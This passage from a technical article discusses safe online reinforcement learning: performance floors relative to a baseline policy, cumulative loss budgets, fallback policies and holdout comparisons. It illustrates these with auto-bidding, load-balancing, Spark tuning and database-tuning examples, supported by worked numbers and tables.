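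Mou and colleagues also use closeness to the baseline to enforce their floor. Their learner explores for a limited number of consecutive steps each day, and each exploratory bid must be within a distance ξ of the old policy's bid. Suppose a change of one unit in the bid alters its long-run value by at most L. A single exploratory step then loses at most L · ξ. Since the per-step losses add up to the episode's loss, n exploratory steps lose at most

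n · L · ξ,

ignoring discounting. With L = 10, n = 5 and a tolerance of 5, ξ can be at most 0.1.

An operator rarely knows the value of L. In *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) object that this makes ξ hard to choose, and that the limit blocks good bids as well as bad ones.

### Does each episode affect a different person?

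Mou and colleagues tested their exploration policy on 1,300 real advertisers with a tolerance of 5%. The total value won was 1.83% lower than under the old policy. With plain random variation around the old bids, it was 3.32% lower. Both losses are within the tolerance, but the constraint applies to each advertiser's value, and a total for the whole group can't show whether every advertiser was protected. If all the advertisers normally won the same value, a 1.83% total loss could mean that a tenth of them lost 18.3% each while the others lost nothing.

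How a learner explores also affects how much its losses vary. Li, Zheng and colleagues add random noise to the bidding policy's parameters at the start of a day and keep it fixed all day. In a simulation, they compared this with adding new noise to every bid, after adjusting both methods to give the same average return. With new noise each time, a high bid is usually followed by lower ones, because the policy adjusts its bids to spend the budget evenly. With fixed noise, a policy that bids too high or too low does so all day, so returns vary more.

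That is useful for learning, since the best days show what works, but the advertisers who have the worst days bear the losses. A limit on expected value, calculated before the random draw, treats the two methods as equally safe. When each episode belongs to a different person, the operator should judge the policy after the draw or step in during the episode. In sepsis treatment, the reward deficit is used to step in during a single patient's episode.

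Choosing a definition is harder when some users are regular and others occasional. A cumulative budget for each user suits regular users, as in search ranking, but not a shop that advertises once a year. A platform that serves both could apply a floor to every campaign at first and allow a cumulative budget only for advertisers who have built one up. This delays learning, because the platform can run only cautious experiments on occasional advertisers. Regular advertisers also bear more of the exploration, though they will use the improved policy most.

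### Is the baseline acceptable, and does its value hold?

If the old policy gives 5% of patients the wrong dose, a learner that makes the same mistake meets any limit set relative to that policy. An absolute floor would reveal the problem but not solve it, because the learner would have no acceptable policy to fall back on. The operator should find a better baseline, from logged data or expert advice, before starting to explore.

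An acceptable baseline can also change in value as demand or the users change. With a tolerance of 1, the same learner might get opposite verdicts from an absolute floor and a relative one:

| Demand | Baseline's value | Learner's value | Absolute floor of 9 | Relative floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 9.5 | met | 9, met |
| Weak | 7 | 6.5 | missed | 6, met |
| Strong | 14 | 10 | met | 13, missed |

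When demand is strong, the absolute floor fails to detect a loss of 4 per episode.

A relative floor therefore needs a current estimate of V_b, and a simulator may not provide one. Mou and colleagues compared ten bidding policies in a simulator and on the live system. The policy that ranked first in the simulator ranked ninth in live use, where it reduced the value won by 2.5%. The best live policy gained 4.4% but had ranked seventh in the simulator. The simulator left out one stage of the auction and kept market prices fixed, although real prices depend on everyone's bids.

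A better method is to keep running the baseline on a random share of the traffic. The baseline and the learner then face the same demand, so the difference between their results measures the learner's effect. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) suggests this for video streaming, where a continuous test could show when a learner does much worse than a simple rule. In Pinterest's live test, Zhou and colleagues also ran both policies on the same serving infrastructure, so a difference in equipment could not explain the result.

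The size of the baseline group determines how quickly the operator can notice a problem. Suppose there are 2,000 episodes a day, rewards have a standard deviation of 3, and 5% of episodes use the baseline. The standard error of the daily difference is

√(3²/100 + 3²/1,900) = 0.31,

which gives a margin of about 0.6 at 95% confidence. A shortfall of 1 would usually show up within a day or two, but one of 0.2 would take more than a week. A permanent baseline group also gives up part of the benefit of learning. If the learner eventually earns 1.76 more per episode, a 5% share costs 0.088 per episode on average.

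The comparison must include the episodes in which a fallback policy took over. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a learned policy that chooses configurations for requests on a live platform. Depending on the type of request, 5% to 15% of traffic has no valid learned configuration and uses the old default. The live tests count this traffic as part of the learner's group. Excluding it could bias the comparison, because the requests that fall back may differ from the rest.

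Including the requests that the learner did not handle gives the correct overall effect but dilutes the effect on those it did. If the learner causes a loss of 2% on 90% of requests, the group as a whole loses 1.8%. An owner who bears the total loss needs the 1.8% figure, while an individual user has more reason to care about the 2%.

Comparing two policies side by side is less reliable when they compete for the same resources. If the learner's bids raise prices for everyone, the baseline group also does worse, so the difference between the groups understates the harm. One solution is a *switchback experiment*, in which the whole system alternates between the policies, for example every few hours. This works only if the effects of one period fade before the next begins. Rawat counts switchback experiments as a normal part of production work.

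### Do effects outlast the episode?

Suppose a learner earns 11 in an episode but wears out a machine, so that the baseline earns 7 instead of 10 in the next one. The first episode meets the floor of 9, but its contribution after subtracting the later loss is 11 − 3 = 8, which is below the floor.

The operator can penalize each episode for the state in which it leaves the system, or extend the episode until the effects have ended. Zhou and colleagues had to consider this at Pinterest, where the learner makes a decision each day but a campaign may last much longer. They therefore reported results for campaigns that finished during the test, in addition to the overall results. Longer episodes give the learner less frequent feedback and make off-policy evaluation harder.

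Some systems have no natural episodes but recover if a sensible policy takes over in time. Mao and colleagues studied a load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests among servers. For each request, their learner chooses a server and a waiting time, after which it may send a copy to another server. Copies reduce delays when the servers have spare capacity but can overwhelm a busy system. The longer requests remain unfinished, the lower the reward.

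When the longest queue reaches 100 requests, a fallback policy takes over and sends each new request to the shortest queue, without making copies, until all the queues are empty. This safety rule is based on states, so it allows any action until the system enters an unsafe region.

The learner also receives a penalty for the time the fallback policy is in control. Without this penalty, an untrained learner would get more reward by filling the queues quickly, because the fallback policy performs better than the learner's own early attempts. If violations start again after a long stable period, the learner temporarily acts more randomly, since the workload has probably changed.

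Mao and colleagues simulated ten servers with different speeds. Without warning, they increased the proportion of small requests, then doubled the request rate, and finally shuffled the servers' speeds. Each change soon pushed a queue past 100 requests, and the fallback policy took over. No queue reached 300 requests, and response times stayed below the target of 100 milliseconds as the learner adapted. In a separate test, a learner with no fallback policy let the queues grow without limit in the first 1% of training.

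The trained learner's mean and 90th-percentile response times were also lower than those of the best fixed rule, by 9.8% on one workload and 11.5% on another.

Mao and colleagues prove that the restriction doesn't change the best policy if that policy never enters an unsafe state. With random arrivals, this condition can hold only approximately, because a burst of requests could fill a queue under any policy. The theorem also covers only the final policy, so it doesn't limit losses while the learner is adapting. Their results therefore don't establish their claim that the learner never does worse than the fallback policy.

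The method works only if the effects of bad actions fade. If the servers finish 10 requests a second and 9 arrive, a backlog of 300 clears in five minutes. If 11 arrive every second, the backlog keeps growing however the requests are distributed. Mao and colleagues point out that self-driving cars have no fallback policy that is guaranteed to be safe. For such systems, intervening only once the state is dangerous may be too late, so the learner needs a check before each action.

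### A production case: tuning Spark

Apache Spark is a widely used system for processing large datasets, and its speed depends on many settings. *Rockhopper* (Kroth, Matusevych and colleagues, 2025) describes a tuner that learns better settings while customers use the system. Microsoft released it in June 2024 as part of its Fabric data service. It improved the performance of customers' workloads in production by about 20% while changing only three settings for each query. The method is designed to cope with noisy measurements and keep slowdowns rare, but the overall figure doesn't show how many queries became slower.

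A cumulative limit suits this system because a poor setting slows down a query without doing lasting damage, most of the harm shows up in the running time, and the same customer often runs the query again. Suppose 25 trial runs each take 10% longer than with the default settings, and every later run takes 20% less time than the default. The customer then recovers the lost time after 13 of the later runs. A customer who runs the query only once gains nothing from the trials.

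According to Microsoft's documentation for autotune, which is apparently the same tuner, finding good settings often takes 20 to 25 runs. The feature is off by default, so customers choose whether to use it. It can also skip a run in which a query processes an unusually large amount of data, since such a run would be slow under almost any settings and misleading to compare with earlier runs.

Researchers who test database tuners also measure performance against the default configuration. *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (2026) counts the trial configurations that perform worse than the default, which corresponds to a floor on every trial with no tolerance. It also adds up performance over the whole tuning process, which corresponds to the cumulative constraint. The paper's own tuner, SysInsight, tried only one configuration worse than the default on each of two standard transaction-processing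 tests. A tuner can do well on the cumulative measure and still try many bad configurations, so an operator who cares about individual trials needs both figures.

Live exploration is less common in automated bidding. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) reports that many industrial bidding systems still train on logged data because of concerns about safety and stability.

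### Using a safety function and an episode floor together

The definitions give the following verdicts on the two-step example when the learner knows the true values:

| Definition | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety function with τ = 1 | allowed | allowed | refused |
| At most 0.01 expected breakages, checked before each action | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Cumulative constraint with α = 0.1 | allowed, adds 2 to the budget | allowed while the budget lasts, uses 1 | allowed, adds 2.76 to the budget |
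| Episode-wise floor of 9, judged before a random draw | allowed | allowed in up to half of episodes | allowed |
| Reward deficit of at most 1 | allowed | refused | allowed |
| Floor of 9, checked before each action | allowed | refused | allowed |
| Safety function and floor, both checked before each action | allowed | refused | refused |

Off-policy evaluation has no row of its own because it is a way of testing one of these limits on logged data.

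Only the combination in the last row keeps the useful action and rules out the other two. The safety function first removes every action that could cause damage, in this case z. The learner then checks its preferred action against F, as in the reward version of SOOPER's test. If the action fails this check, the baseline policy chooses instead.

The predicted value in that check must include the effect of the safety function on later steps. Suppose the learner takes x and earns 3, and the baseline is predicted to earn another 8, for a total of 11. If the safety function then rejects the baseline's action in 30% of cases and shuts the system down, the expected total is 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. The action would have passed the check at 11, even though 8.6 is below the floor. For the same reason, StepMix should build its candidate policies from permitted actions only. If a filter changes the actions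 afterwards, the policy that runs is not the one StepMix checked.

The baseline and the emergency fallback may be different policies. A shutdown may be the safest response to danger but a very poor way to meet a performance floor. An operator who uses both policies needs to estimate how often each will take over.

Li, Zheng and colleagues use a similar combination in automated bidding. The advertiser's budget is a hard limit on spending, and their algorithm, SEAS, adds a floor on the day's total value, set at (1 − ε) times the normal value of a known safe policy. Before each bid, SEAS makes the same kind of check, with the safe policy in place of the baseline. If several safe policies are available, it uses the one that gives the highest value, so more bids pass.

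SEAS provably keeps the expected return at or above the floor, whatever the exploration policy proposes, if it has the exact values of the safe policies. A live operator has only estimates, and if these are too high, SEAS may allow bids that it should reject. Using lower confidence bounds instead would reduce this risk but would also allow fewer experiments.

In a simulation with estimated values, SEAS met the floor at every tolerance tested:

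| Permitted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|
| 40% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 13.7% |
| 20% | 3.9% |
| 10% | −0.2% |
| 5% | −0.4% |
| 1% | −0.5% |

A negative loss means that exploration earned slightly more than the safe policy. Another simulation measured how much the learner improved after training on each method's data. The learner improved by 15.2% with no safety limit, 10.9% with SEAS and 3.3% with Mou and colleagues' method, which keeps bids within a fixed range around the old policy's bids. Checking the value of each bid therefore allowed more useful experiments than keeping every bid close to the old one.

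Li, Zheng and colleagues collected data on Alibaba's live platform from 20,000 campaigns in each of four rounds, adjusting bids every half hour. They then tested each newly trained policy on 1,500 campaigns for ten days. The policies gained 1.8% to 3.6% more value than a fixed baseline. These tests measured the policies after training, so the only evidence that SEAS kept performance above the floor during exploration comes from simulation.
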